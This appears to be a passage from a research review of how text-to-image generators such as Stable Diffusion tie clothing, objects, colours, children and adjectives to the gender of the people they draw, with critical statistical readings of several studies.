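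For skirts in DALL-E 2's pictures, two reasonable predictions differ widely. In the neutral pictures, skirts appeared on 5% of women and no men, so a prediction based on these rates is that practically everyone in a skirt will be a woman. The other prediction assumes that the generator first determines the person's gender, with a 40% chance of a woman, and then draws the skirt as reliably as it did in the explicit setting, 97% of the time for women and 79% for men. Women would then be only 45% of the people in skirts. The same assumption gives 86% for dresses, because DALL-E 2 so rarely succeeded in drawing a man in one.

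Real generators probably fall somewhere between these predictions, since they don't fix the person's gender before processing the rest of the prompt. Only a direct test with the prompt "a person in a skirt" can show where they fall. The test would also have to record failures, because a generator can leave out the skirt.

### Clothing tests from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies have run that test. Girrbach and colleagues came closest, with object prompts that name jewellery or intimate wear. The automated search by Plitsis and colleagues also found that the phrase "wearing a formal attire" pushed pictures toward men. Neither study was designed to compare garments.

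Most recent counts of clothing don't compare men with women. For *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) generated 66,240 pictures of people in 92 occupations with FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. They placed each worker in no particular setting, a fitting one or an unrelated one, and had a vision-language model list the garments. Work clothes tended to persist across settings. On all four generators, the frequency of coats on pharmacists changed by less than five percentage points between the three conditions.

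Kolli and colleagues report garments by occupation, not by gender, but their result shows how closely generators tie some garments to jobs. Scrubs, unlike skirts or jeans, imply a job, so a prompt for "a person in scrubs" may work much like a prompt for a nurse or a surgeon. The share of women in the resulting images could then reflect the gender that the generator associates with the job.

*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) covers newer commercial systems but compares nationalities. Traditional attire appeared in 31% of DALL-E 3's pictures and 26% of Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview's. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) had people rate how revealing the outfits in generated pictures were, from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings by age and race.

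How revealing an outfit is can matter as much as which garments it includes, but a list of 15 everyday items doesn't measure it. A nude figure scores zero on every item. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports the results of prompting the ten most-downloaded models on CivitAI, a site where users share modified image generators, with the single words "woman" and "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, from which most of these models derive, showed the same contrast less strongly. The experiment was meant as an illustration and used the same starting noise for every model, so it doesn't give a reliable rate. Still, the contrast is far larger than a few points' difference in shirts or slacks.

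Some of the clothing data that researchers use restrict certain items to one gender. *OmniTry* (2025) presents a system for showing people in clothes they haven't put on. Its test set includes dresses and jewellery only for women and ties only for men. A system could therefore do well on this test without putting a man in a dress, which all three generators failed to do in 2022.

*GeoBiaset* (2026) builds its clothing prompts from separate lists of masculine and feminine garments and adds the word "masculine" or "feminine" to each prompt. Several garments are on both lists, including a trench coat for white people and a boubou, a loose West African robe, for Black people, though the feminine list adds a headwrap to the boubou. The name of such a garment alone is weak evidence of the wearer's gender. Zhang and colleagues tested mainly Western clothes with annotators in the United States, so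 their results can't show which gender a generator would give "a person in a boubou".

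## What else changes when only the gender word changes

Changing the gender word in a prompt can change more of the picture than the person's clothes. The generator also fills in the rest of the scene, such as what the person is holding and what is behind them. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Yankun Wu, Yuta Nakashima and Noa Garcia compared whole pictures, including the surroundings, generated from prompts that differed only in the gender word.

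Most of their prompts were ordinary captions rather than templates. From four collections of captioned pictures, they kept the captions that contained "person" or "people" and no other word for a human being. They excluded words such as "mother", "king", "astronaut", "couple" and "American". They then swapped in "woman" or "man" to make triplets, such as "a person at a table with a dog in a kitchen" and its two gendered versions. A fifth set contained ChatGPT-written sentences about people at work, with "female" or "male" added before the job title.

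| Source of the prompts | Triplets | Starting noises per triplet | Pictures per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 51,219 | 1 | 153,657 |
| Flickr30k | 16,507 | 1 | 49,521 |
| TextCaps | 4,041 | 1 | 12,123 |
| Job sentences | 811 | 5 | 12,165 |
| GCC | 418 | 5 | 6,270 |

All three prompts in a triplet started from the same random noise, so any difference within a triplet comes from the changed word. The automatic swap sometimes produced bad English. One caption about "a small group of people" hiking became "a small men of people".

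The researchers ran every triplet on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1. All three date from 2022, so the results describe an early generation of models. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 use the same text encoder, while 1.4 uses a different one.

### How close a neutral prompt is to each gender

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia compared the neutral version with each gendered version at three stages: the output of the text encoder, the grid at the end of denoising, and the finished picture. At each stage, a long list of numbers represents the prompt or picture. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. They compared the finished pictures using several measures, some based on pixels and others on image-recognition networks such as CLIP. They also counted the objects in each picture and compared the counts. The table shows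 some results for Stable Diffusion 2.0 on the GCC captions.

| What is compared | Neutral and feminine | Neutral and masculine |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoding | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Denoised grid | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Picture, by pixel structure | 0.543 | 0.571 |
| Picture, by CLIP | 0.797 | 0.817 |
| Objects in the picture | 0.382 | 0.425 |

The neutral version is closer to the masculine one in every row. The same is true of the denoised grids and the objects in all 15 combinations of prompt set and model.

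The CLIP result is less general. On COCO and Flickr30k, which supply 93% of the triplets, CLIP scores the neutral pictures as slightly closer to the feminine ones on all three models (0.861 against 0.859 for COCO on Stable Diffusion 2.0). The researchers describe the masculine lean as consistent across all sets and models, which is true of most of their measures but not of CLIP. CLIP learned from captions, so it probably responds more to what a picture shows than to its layout. The evidence that neutral prompts produce masculine-looking content is therefore weaker than the evidence about layout.

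All these gaps are small. Replacing "person" with "man" lowers the object similarity from 1 to 0.425, and replacing it with "woman" lowers it to 0.382. Most of the change comes from altering the word at all, and only the 0.043 difference depends on which gender the new word names. This gap is the largest of the 15 for objects, and the smallest is 0.014. The triplets don't include a neutral substitute such as "human", which would have shown how much any change of wording changes a picture.

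A similarity gap can't be read as a female share either. Suppose a neutral picture is more similar to a gendered picture by an amount d when both show the same gender, and that a fraction q of the neutral pictures show men. Then:

gap = (2q − 1) × d

If the gap is 0.02, 60% of the neutral pictures would show men when d is 0.10, and 75% would when d is 0.04. The comparisons don't give the value of d, so a small gap could mean either a mild or a strong male default.

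Chance is unlikely to explain why neutral prompts produce images closer to the masculine ones, at least for one prompt. In a further test, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to generate images from the neutral, masculine and feminine versions of a caption about a person looking at falling balloons, with 1,000 different starting noises. The neutral version's object similarity was 0.773 with the masculine version and 0.733 with the feminine one.

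### A repeat on Stable Diffusion 3

The three researchers' extended journal version, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), adds detail on the objects but uses the same three models. In a newer test, reported in the doctoral thesis *Text-to-Image Generation for Art and Society* (2025), Wu drew 100 neutral prompts from each of the five sets and ran their triplets from three starting noises on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

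The gap in the text encoding almost disappeared, at no more than 0.0002 in either direction. The denoised grids still leaned masculine on all five sets, by 0.008 to 0.025, similar to the older models. For the finished pictures, CLIP similarity leaned feminine on three of the five sets, while two other image-recognition networks leaned masculine on all five.

These results complicate the researchers' earlier conclusion that the bias originates in the text encoding, because the lean in the grid remained even when the lean in the text had nearly disappeared. The text encoder could still be the source, since a very small difference in its output could have a large effect on the image. But the results mean that the cosine similarity of two prompts is a poor guide to how differently the generator will treat them.

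Wu did not count objects in the Stable Diffusion 3 pictures. The findings on objects below therefore rest on the 2022 models.

### Named objects and added objects

Some objects appear in a picture because the prompt asks for them, and others because the generator needs something to complete the scene. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia separated these with the help of cross-attention, the part of the network that connects patches of the picture to words. At every denoising step, the network scores how well each patch matches each word. It turns the scores for a patch into weights that add up to 1, and then gives the patch a mixture of the words' information in those proportions:

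weights = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q holds a list of numbers for each patch, K holds one for each word, d is the length of those lists, and softmax makes the weights add up to 1. If "dog" has a weight of 0.7 for a patch, most of the information that patch receives from the prompt is about the dog.

Combining a word's weights over all layers and steps produces a map of where in the picture the word had influence. The researchers rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and treated everything above 0.35 as the word's region. Separate software then named and outlined the objects in the finished picture. An object counted as "guided" if more than 70% of its pixels lay inside some word's region. A basket of 1,000 pixels with 800 inside the region of "picnic" would qualify. (For people the threshold was 25%, because a word's region may cover only the face.)

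This gives five groups, which the researchers illustrate with the prompt "young women having a picnic at the park during daytime".

| Group | Named in the prompt | Inside a word's region | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly guided | yes | yes | picnic |
| Implicitly guided | no | yes | basket, blanket |
| Explicitly independent | yes | no | park |
| Implicitly independent | no | no | grass |
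| Hidden | yes | not detected | daytime |

The researchers used a chi-squared test to check whether the object counts differed between genders by more than chance would explain. Counts of objects that the generator added, such as the blanket and the grass, differed between the masculine and feminine prompts on every set and model, with p-values below 0.00001. For objects that the prompt named, all p-values were above 0.1 on four of the five sets.

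COCO is the only set where the named objects inside a word's region also differed by gender, with p-values of 0.00004 or less. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* reports this in its main text, though its conclusions describe named objects as similar across genders. COCO is by far the largest set, and a larger sample can reveal a smaller difference, so the named objects probably do vary a little with gender.

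Sample size is unlikely to fully explain why added objects clearly differed by gender and named objects did not. On Flickr30k, 83% of the Stable Diffusion 2.0 pictures contained a named object inside a word's region, and 95% contained an added one.

Part of the contrast follows from the design. All three prompts in a triplet name the same things, so the counts of named objects can differ only if the generator leaves something out, draws extra copies or draws it in a form that the software doesn't detect. The result shows that these models followed instructions to include an object about equally well for men and women. They didn't always do so for clothes, as with the men drawn without the dresses that the prompts requested.

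### What the models added for men and women

For each object, the researchers divided its count in pictures from masculine prompts by its total count in pictures from masculine and feminine prompts. A score of 0.5 means the object appeared equally often with both kinds of prompt, and 0.25 means it appeared three times as often with feminine prompts.

On Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the Flickr30k captions, masculine prompts produced more sports imagery, with scores of 0.91 for baseball teams, 0.89 for skateboarders and 0.86 for golfers. Feminine prompts produced more family and food imagery, with scores of 0.11 for "family", 0.31 for "child", 0.22 for "salad" and 0.25 for "meal". The triplets excluded captions that mentioned children, so the generator added these children unprompted. Smiles and flowers were also more common with feminine prompts on several sets.

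The software counts golfers, beards and ponytails as "objects", so some of the difference in objects between images from neutral and gendered prompts reflects the person in the picture rather than the surroundings.

*Stable Diffusion Exposed* uses musical instruments as its opening example. The prompts "a person playing an instrument", "a man playing an instrument" and "a woman playing an instrument" gave pictures with different instruments. The results section doesn't match particular instruments to genders, however. It reports only that the general label "instrument" leaned feminine, with a score of 0.17, among the background objects in the GCC pictures. One instrument with masculine prompts and five with feminine ones would give that score, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The score may well come from counts that small, because an object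 needed only five appearances with one kind of prompt to be included in the set. Girrbach and colleagues' neutral prompts are better evidence on instruments.

Scores for backgrounds are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the GCC pictures, stone buildings appeared only with masculine prompts and dirt fields mostly with feminine ones, while in the TextCaps pictures "field" was associated more with masculine prompts. The researchers displayed the most lopsided objects out of hundreds, and rare objects are more likely to look lopsided by chance. The associations of men with sport and women with children are more credible because they recur across datasets and models.

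The software's labels can be wrong. On the TextCaps pictures, "cocktail dress" had a score of 1, meaning it appeared only with masculine prompts, while "dress" had a score of 0.09. The software was probably mislabelling dinner jackets. In a check of 100 pictures, people confirmed 227 of the 235 detections of things named in the prompts. But the main findings concern objects that the prompts didn't mention, which the check didn't cover.

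### A man or a woman with an unspecified item

Mannering counted the ties and handbags in a broader test of the objects that models add when a prompt calls for an object but doesn't name one. The test used 50 templates, such as "things owned by a man", each filled in with "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". Mannering made five pictures for each of the 200 prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and another five on DALL·E mini, a small open model.

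On Stable Diffusion, male prompts also produced more knives, trucks and bicycles, and female prompts more umbrellas, bowls and cups. The evidence is strongest for ties and handbags. Tested against an even split, the p-value is far below 0.001 for ties and about 0.002 for handbags. This calculation treats each detection as independent, and the table gives the results for other objects.

| Object | Male prompts | Female prompts | p-value |
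|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Baseball bat | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Knife | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Truck | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Bowl | 3 | 9 | 0.15 |
| Cup | 2 | 7 | 0.18 |
| Umbrella | 2 | 5 | 0.45 |

Most of these differences could easily be due to chance. Even the difference in bicycles is uncertain, because the detector found 51 kinds of object besides people, and one picture of a bicycle rack could account for several of the nine bicycles. After a strict correction for that many comparisons, only the difference in ties would remain significant.

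Mannering also compared all the objects at once and reported a p-value of 0.000009 for Stable Diffusion. Neckties account for about a quarter of the underlying statistic. Without them, the p-value is about 0.005 by a rough recalculation from the published counts, so the two sets of objects probably differ in other ways too. But the test is unreliable when many counts are this low, and it doesn't show which other objects differ.

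DALL·E mini's pictures repeated the result for ties (33 against 5) but not for handbags (1 against 1), and they showed more knives with women than with men. The model's overall p-value was 0.042. Mannering treats a higher p-value as a sign of less bias and suggests that OpenAI's safety measures may explain it. However, DALL·E mini was not an OpenAI model, and its p-value would be higher anyway because the detector recognised far fewer objects in its pictures, an explanation Mannering also mentions.

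### From added objects to cues

Like the garment counts, these object counts can only suggest cues. The two kinds of evidence agree best for sport, where masculine prompts add athletes and neutral prompts about football produce almost only men. Researchers would need to test bowls and umbrellas with neutral prompts before calling them cues.

The same caution applies to the stability of named objects. A generator could draw a guitar equally reliably for men and women and still draw mostly men for "a person with a guitar". The triplets can't show this because their neutral prompts don't isolate the effect of the guitar.

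*Stable Diffusion Exposed* advises users to name more of the objects they want, to reduce gender differences in the rest of the scene. The results support that advice when the prompt also states a gender. In a neutral prompt, each added object is a possible gender cue, so a more detailed prompt could make the surroundings more equal but the balance of men and women less equal. The researchers also advise users who want a balance of men and women to state the gender, which avoids this problem.

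## Colours, children and mood words as gender cues

An image prompt for "a person in a market" may add that the person is holding something pink, has a child along or looks thoughtful. None of these details specifies a gender, but any of them could be a cue. Plitsis and colleagues wrote a program, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, that looks for such cues automatically. Two of the prompts it found, about a marketplace and a café, suggest that colours and children can matter more than the place. Those two examples are much weaker evidence than the program's overall results.

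### How the search writes a prompt

The search pairs an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5 in most experiments, with a language model, Mistral 7B. The language model receives an instruction to write one sentence asking for a photo of a person, without mentioning gender or using gendered pronouns. The sentence has a fixed opening, such as "A photo of a person in a". The program then extends it one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word):

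1. The program keeps ten unfinished prompts. It draws 100 candidates at random from the continuations that the language model rates as most likely.
2. The generator takes ten pictures that are halfway through denoising and runs a step on them with each candidate. A simple classifier reads the network's internal activity and estimates how likely each picture is to show the target gender.
3. The program scores the candidates and keeps the ten best.
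4. These steps repeat until the sentence ends or reaches 20 tokens, and the program returns the prompt with the highest score.

Halfway is a sensible point at which to read the gender, since Zaleska and colleagues could already predict it from about step 15 of 50. The score has two parts:

score = log(probability of the text) + λ × log(average probability of the target gender)

The first part rewards sentences that the language model would plausibly write, and the second rewards a lean toward the target gender. λ sets how much naturalness the search trades for a stronger lean. Suppose that adding "with a child" raises the average probability of a woman from 0.5 to 0.7. At λ = 10, this adds 10 × log(0.7/0.5), or about 3.4, to the score, so the phrase scores higher than an alternative with no such effect unless the alternative is more than 29 times as probable. At λ = 100, the alternative would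 have to be about 400 trillion times as probable. The text then stays readable mainly because the search considers only likely continuations.

Plitsis and colleagues also tried a method that adjusts the words to raise the classifier's estimate, regardless of readability. It produced strings such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody", and at least 94% of its prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 revealed the gender.

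After each search, a language model removed any prompts that revealed a gender. The researchers then made ten pictures from each remaining prompt and labelled the faces with a different classifier, trained on photographs of celebrities. Using a different classifier helps guard against prompts that scored well only because of errors in the classifier used during the search.

### Searches for jobs and everyday scenes

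When the language model wrote prompts about people at work without the search, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced 69% men. Searching for men at λ = 100 raised this to 91%, and searching for women raised the percentage of women from 27% to 66%. A much simpler approach, asking the language model for prompts that subtly favour one gender, gave 85% men or 46% women. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search therefore found cues for women that were not among the language model's own stereotypes.

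The simpler approach did better on newer generators. On Flux it reached 81% men and 68% women, while the best searches reached 68% and 53%. It also beat the search on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the search, which used one half-finished picture instead of ten on these two models to save computation. Still, a language model's guesses about what sounds masculine or feminine are enough to substantially shift the gender balance of newer generators' images.

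The everyday searches used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and covered a person with an object, doing an activity, in a "context" or in a place. Each table cell gives the percentage of pictures showing a man, then the percentage showing a woman.

| Kind of prompt | No guidance | Guided toward men | Guided toward women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 10 / 0 | 54 / 26 | 20 / 70 |
| Activity | 35 / 35 | 73 / 7 | 48 / 52 |
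| Context | 35 / 35 | 80 / 10 | 31 / 69 |
| Place | 44 / 36 | 64 / 36 | 47 / 53 |

Where the percentages of women and men don't add up to 100, the remaining pictures had no face that the classifier could label. Guiding activity prompts toward women raised the percentage of women from 35% to 52%, but also that of men from 35% to 48%. Among pictures with a labelled face, the female share therefore rose only from 50% to 52%. For places it rose from 45% to 53%. In both cases the search mostly found prompts that produce recognisable faces. The shift for contexts is more convincing, because the female share rose from 50% to 69%.

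The unguided figures for objects (10% men and 0% women) can't serve as a baseline because so few of those pictures received a gender label. The guided figures show that object prompts can lean towards men or women, but they don't show how much the guidance contributed.

The search also worked for scenes with several people, where the researchers counted every face. Women made up 39% of the faces without guidance, 49% with guidance toward women and 22% with guidance toward men. One prompt that favoured women described a birthday party with balloons, and one that favoured men described five people with backpacks and maps at the edge of a forest.

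### The marketplace and the café

One prompt from the search for women describes a person in "a Malawi village marketplace, holding a vibrant pink, with a child". Another describes a person in "a quaint European café, sipping hot chocolate while reading a book", under dim light in a vintage interior. Plitsis and colleagues attribute the lean toward women to modifiers such as pink, the child and the reading, rather than to the places.

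That explanation is plausible, but the two prompts can't establish it. The researchers show sample pictures but no percentages, and they don't show what the generator draws from the same prompts without the modifiers. The search also selected most of the words for the place. It started from "A photo of a person in a" and scored every addition by how much it leaned toward women, so "village marketplace" may have been kept because it leans toward women too.

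A modifier can enter a winning prompt because it is natural, because it favours the target gender or because it follows well from earlier words. So the fact that the café prompt includes hot chocolate doesn't show that hot chocolate had any effect.

Reading is the most doubtful of the suggested cues. One prompt from the search for men describes someone in "an Oxford shirt and chinos" holding a paperback in a cosy living room. The researchers attribute the prompt's lean toward men to the clothes. They may be right, but that would make reading at most a weak cue, since clothing can override it.

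A child is a more credible cue. Girrbach and colleagues found a female share of 88% for baby care, although those prompts describe looking after a child, not just having one nearby. A child in the picture also complicates measurement, because outside the group scenes the pipeline appears to label one face per picture, and that face could be the child's.

### How a modifier can outweigh a place

A generator needs no explicit rule about pink or children to behave in this way. If training captions that mention a child accompany pictures of women more often than pictures of men, a prompt that mentions a child will tend to produce more women. In the ideal case, Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

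odds of a woman with the modifier = odds without it × (frequency of the modifier with women / frequency with men)

Suppose a marketplace prompt gives 40% women, or odds of 40 to 60 (0.67). If "with a child" is three times as common in captions of women at markets as in captions of men there, adding it raises the odds to 2 and the female share to 67%. If pink is also twice as common with women, and the two modifiers are independent, adding both raises the odds to 4 and the share to 80%. The same market can therefore yield mostly men or mostly women, depending on the modifiers.

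Real generators can depart from this rule, because the text encoder compresses the prompt and guidance exaggerates the prompt's effect. The marketplace prompt also lacks a noun after "holding a vibrant pink", so the generator has to put the colour somewhere. If it draws a pink dress, the dress itself may make the figure look like a woman.

Some evidence suggests that the web images generators learn from link pink with girls. *Pink for Princesses, Blue for Superheroes* (2021) examined search results for children's pencil boxes. Boxes for girls were pink and shiny, with unicorns and rainbows, while boxes for boys were blue and green, with superheroes and sea creatures. *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022) summarises earlier research in which people associated pink and pastel toys with girls and black or dark toys with boys. Both works concern children's products, and the searches already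 named a gender. A pink toy is therefore probably a cue for a girl, but these works provide little evidence on whether an adult holding something pink will look like a woman.

### Comparing modifiers with log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of a modifier's strength, because a prompt that already yields 98% men has little room to yield more. Log-odds avoid this problem. For a share p of men, they are:

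log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The value is 0 at 50%, positive when men are the majority and negative when women are. Under Bayes' rule, a modifier with a given frequency ratio adds the same amount to the value whatever the starting share.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompt "artist" gave 58% men. Adding "focusing intently" raised the share to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" instead lowered it to 16%. The first phrase multiplied the odds of a man by 2.7 and the second divided them by 7, so the second had about twice the effect in log-odds (a change of −2.0, compared with +1.0).

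These estimates are rough. Each of the three percentages must come from more than ten pictures, because none is possible with exactly ten. With 20 pictures per prompt, the margin of error would be about 1.4 for the first change and 1.5 for the second, so the effect of "focusing intently" could be due to chance. With 100 pictures, the margins would be about 0.6 and 0.7, and both effects would be clear.

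*Beyond the Prompt* tested a similar word with better controls. It combined five hospital roles with a few words describing the portrait, such as "beautiful" and "corporate", and made 100 pictures of each combination. The table shows the effect of "beautiful" on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Role | Men, no qualifier | Men, "beautiful" | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramedic | 79% | 21% | −2.6 |
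| Surgeon | 98% | 75% | −2.8 |
| Cardiologist | 99% | 65% | −4.0 |
| Hospital director | 99% | 50% | −4.6 |

The word's effect looks far larger for paramedics (58 percentage points) than for surgeons (23), but the two effects are nearly the same in log-odds. The larger values for cardiologists and directors are less certain, because each depends on a single woman among the 100 pictures made without the word. Nurses were women in every picture with or without the word, so any effect on them can't be measured.

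The other qualifiers test whether any added word would have as much effect as "beautiful". With "aesthetic", the share of men stayed at 97% for surgeons and moved only to 67% for paramedics. "Beautiful" is therefore a strong gender cue for this model, even though it described the portrait and the role stayed the same.

The searches that Plitsis and colleagues ran for six fixed occupations also look different in log-odds. Guidance toward men raised the share of men among engineers from 73% to 84%, and guidance toward women raised the share of women from 21% to 68%. These are log-odds changes of about 0.7 and 2.1. In all six occupations, the search moved the log-odds further toward women (by 1.5 to 2.1) than toward men (by 0.7 to 1.0). For activities, the change was larger toward men (2.3) than toward women (0.1). Modifiers therefore don't always shift images more easily toward men. Some of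 the change toward women may come from gender words that the filter missed.

### How reliable are the individual prompts?

The filter missed some prompts that indicate gender. One prompt for a doctor includes "her patient's well-being", and one for a person with a cat includes "their breasts". These two are not neutral, so they provide no evidence about subtle cues. A third, for a beret in the style of Angela Davis, names a woman without stating her gender.

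Other prompts are neutral but badly formed. One about a sculptor ends with "holding a chisel and", probably because of the 20-token limit. Plitsis and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how plausible the prompts were. The average rating was 3.76 for prompts from the unguided language model, 2.82 for those from the search at λ = 10 and 2.60 at λ = 100. Many of the prompts are therefore sentences that few users would type, although their individual words and phrases are fairly ordinary.

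The share for any single prompt is also very uncertain. For a baker with an apron and a loaf of bread, eight of nine faces (89%) were men's, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The average over a whole set of prompts is much more precise, so the totals in the table above are more reliable than any single example.

Two of the published prompts nearly isolate the effect of a single object. Both describe a medical professional in a lab coat in a modern hospital, but one mentions a stethoscope and the other a clipboard. Men appeared in 67% of the stethoscope pictures and 30% of the clipboard pictures. If these were six out of nine and three out of ten, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The researchers also found the two prompts in separate searches, one for men and one for women, which makes a contrast more likely to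 appear among the examples.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *IMPLICIT-Bench* that picking prompts because their first pictures looked biased can overstate the bias. They generated three pictures for each of 4,705 scenes on Qwen-Image and kept the 1,831 scenes that leaned toward a stereotype. When they generated new pictures for 300 of the kept scenes, only 61% leaned that way again. Their scenes cover race, religion and other attributes as well as gender, but the same problem applies to any prompt picked this way.

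Plitsis and colleagues also ranked words by comparing the average share of men in images from prompts with and without each word. "Focusing", "thoughtful", "computer" and "saxophone" were associated with men, and "cozy", "garden", "tending" and "creating" with women. Averaging over many prompts makes this comparison less sensitive to chance. But a word's apparent effect may come from the jobs it appears with. "Garden", for example, often appears in prompts about gardeners.

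### A direct test of pink and a child

Few studies directly test colours and children as gender cues. *Analyzing Quality, Bias, and Performance in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Masrourisaadat, Sedaghatkish and colleagues, 2024) used 88 prompts on gender, including a person in a pink shirt and a person taking care of children at home, with 16 pictures of each prompt. But it reports only the combined result for all prompts, which was 36% women on Stable Diffusion, excluding unclear figures. It also mentions that DALL-E Mini, an early model, kept drawing men for "A person with long hair", so a detail that people associate with women doesn't necessarily make a generator draw more women.

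*A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) tested colour more systematically, but on eight models that evaluate pictures rather than generate them. Red pictures scored lower on warmth than blue ones. The test treated colour and gender as separate sources of bias, so it doesn't show whether either colour suggests a man or a woman. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied a colour, a toy or the presence of a child while keeping the rest of a neutral prompt fixed.

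Such an experiment would be simple to run. The base prompt would be "a person in a village marketplace, holding a cloth", with the cloth pink, blue or no stated colour, and with or without "with a child" added. Repeating this for a café would give 12 prompts. At 200 usable pictures per prompt, each generator would make 2,400 pictures, compared with the 643,400 that Girrbach and colleagues made with each of theirs. *IMPLICIT-Bench* already uses a similar design, keeping the scene fixed and changing one attribute, but that attribute is gender or race itself.

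The cloth gives the colour a noun to describe. Without it, the model might put pink on a dress only because the prompt doesn't say what is pink. Another prompt with a different companion, such as a dog, would separate the effect of a child from the effect of any companion. The judge would have to label only the adult, and the researchers would have to keep pictures that show both genders, since discarding them would skew the results for prompts with a child.

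The experiment could also show how the cues combine. Suppose the plain marketplace prompt gives 40% women, adding only the pink cloth gives 55%, and adding only the child gives 60%. If the effects add up in log-odds, using both should give 73%. A much higher share would mean that pink and a child reinforce each other, perhaps because together they suggest a mother with a daughter. With 200 pictures per prompt and shares near 50%, the margin of error in log-odds is about 0.4 for the effect of one modifier and about 0.55 for the extra effect of the combination, so detecting a modest reinforcement would require more pictures.

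Researchers would also need to measure each generator's starting gender split instead of assuming it matches that of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with two commercial systems, using prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced mostly women, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 produced mostly men. The same modifier could even out a male majority on one system and increase a female majority on the other.

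### Moods and personality

More studies have tested mood and personality words, mostly finding that unpleasant traits produce more pictures of men and gentle traits more pictures of women. *Draw an Ugly Person An Exploration of Generative AIs Perceptions of Ugliness* (2025) found that "arrogant", "intolerant" and "unpleasant" each produced men in more than 14 of 16 pictures, while "sweet", "kind", "gentle" and "pleasant" produced more women than men. Sixteen pictures give only a rough estimate, since even 15 men out of 16 is compatible with a true share as low as 72%. But chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between "unpleasant" and "pleasant", because related words lean the same way.

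The positive words "selfless" and "symmetrical" gave nearly even splits of women and men, and "asymmetrical" and "bitter" were closer to even than most of the negative words. So whether a word is positive or negative can't fully explain the pattern. Mannering cites an earlier finding that "powerful" also made three well-known generators draw more men, though it isn't a negative word.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) examined emotion words in prompts for faces. Negative emotions, not only anger, shifted the faces toward men on all the models. The size of the shift varied with the emotion and with where the model came from. The study suggests that when a prompt names an emotion, the generator also changes other facial features that accompany that emotion in its training pictures.

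Comparing how often women and men smile in generated pictures is another way to check this explanation. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that 74.5% of the women and 33.3% of the men were smiling in pictures made with the generator Ideogram. If half of the people were women, women would be 69% of those smiling and 28% of those not smiling. A prompt for "a smiling person" may give a different share, for the same reason that a prompt for a skirt may. But the association between smiling and women fits the results for "grumpy" and "pleasant" people, and it would explain why a doctor with "compassionate eyes" and a "warm smile" was a woman in 85% of the pictures that Plitsis and colleagues made.

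### Adjectives in nine languages

Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) tested personality words on a larger scale in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*. Their prompt set, MAGBIG, includes 20 adjectives, such as "ambitious", "decisive", "emotional", "gentle", "modest" and "stubborn". Only the adjective changes in the prompt "a photo of the face of an ambitious person", which they used in English and eight other languages. For every prompt, they made 100 pictures with a visible face on five multilingual generators. An automatic classifier labelled the faces, and it agreed with human labels 93% of the time in a check on 250 generated pictures.

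The researchers measured how far each prompt's female share was from 50% and averaged those distances. Two adjectives with shares of 20% and 80%, for example, would have an average distance of 30 points. The adjectives were clearly further from an even split than chance would explain, but not as far as the 150 occupations in the same collection. The comparison with chance is cautious because the researchers' random baseline was about 8 points, while flipping a coin for each picture would give an average distance of about 4 points with 100 pictures per prompt.

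This measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show which adjectives led the generators to draw women. The researchers asked language models to sort the 20 words by stereotype, and they labelled ten masculine and ten feminine. These labels reflect the language models' associations and don't show what the generators drew. The only evidence of direction comes from sample pictures. Those for "emotional person", from two generators in five languages, show mostly women.

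More surprisingly, six starting noises on the generator AltDiffusion produced only women for "ambitious" in German and only men in Japanese. This is weak evidence of a difference between the languages. With 20 adjectives and nine languages, between five and six of the 180 sets of six pictures would be expected to show a single gender even if men and women were equally likely for every prompt. AltDiffusion also does not officially support German, and Friedrich and colleagues found that prompts in unsupported languages gave nearly random results.

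In this study, replacing job titles with longer descriptions, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", usually brought the pictures closer to an even gender split on average. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found a similar shift. When a description of the role replaced the title, the pictured person's gender changed for 15 of 67 occupations, and 13 of those changes were from a man to a woman. Plitsis and colleagues write that more detailed prompts amplify bias, but their claim describes prompts that a program selected for their bias. Added detail can also weaken a stereotype, depending on the words.

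Friedrich and colleagues found no clear link between a language's use of grammatical gender and the strength of the gender bias. *Beyond Content* (2025), however, found that the grammatical gender of the noun for a person can strongly affect whether generators draw a man or a woman. It tested words for personal traits whose grammatical gender differs from the gender that generators tend to draw. For traits with a masculine noun in French, Flux drew men in 20% of pictures from English prompts and 87% from French ones. For masculine nouns in German, the share rose from 3% with English prompts to 85% with German ones. Feminine nouns had a weaker and less consistent effect.

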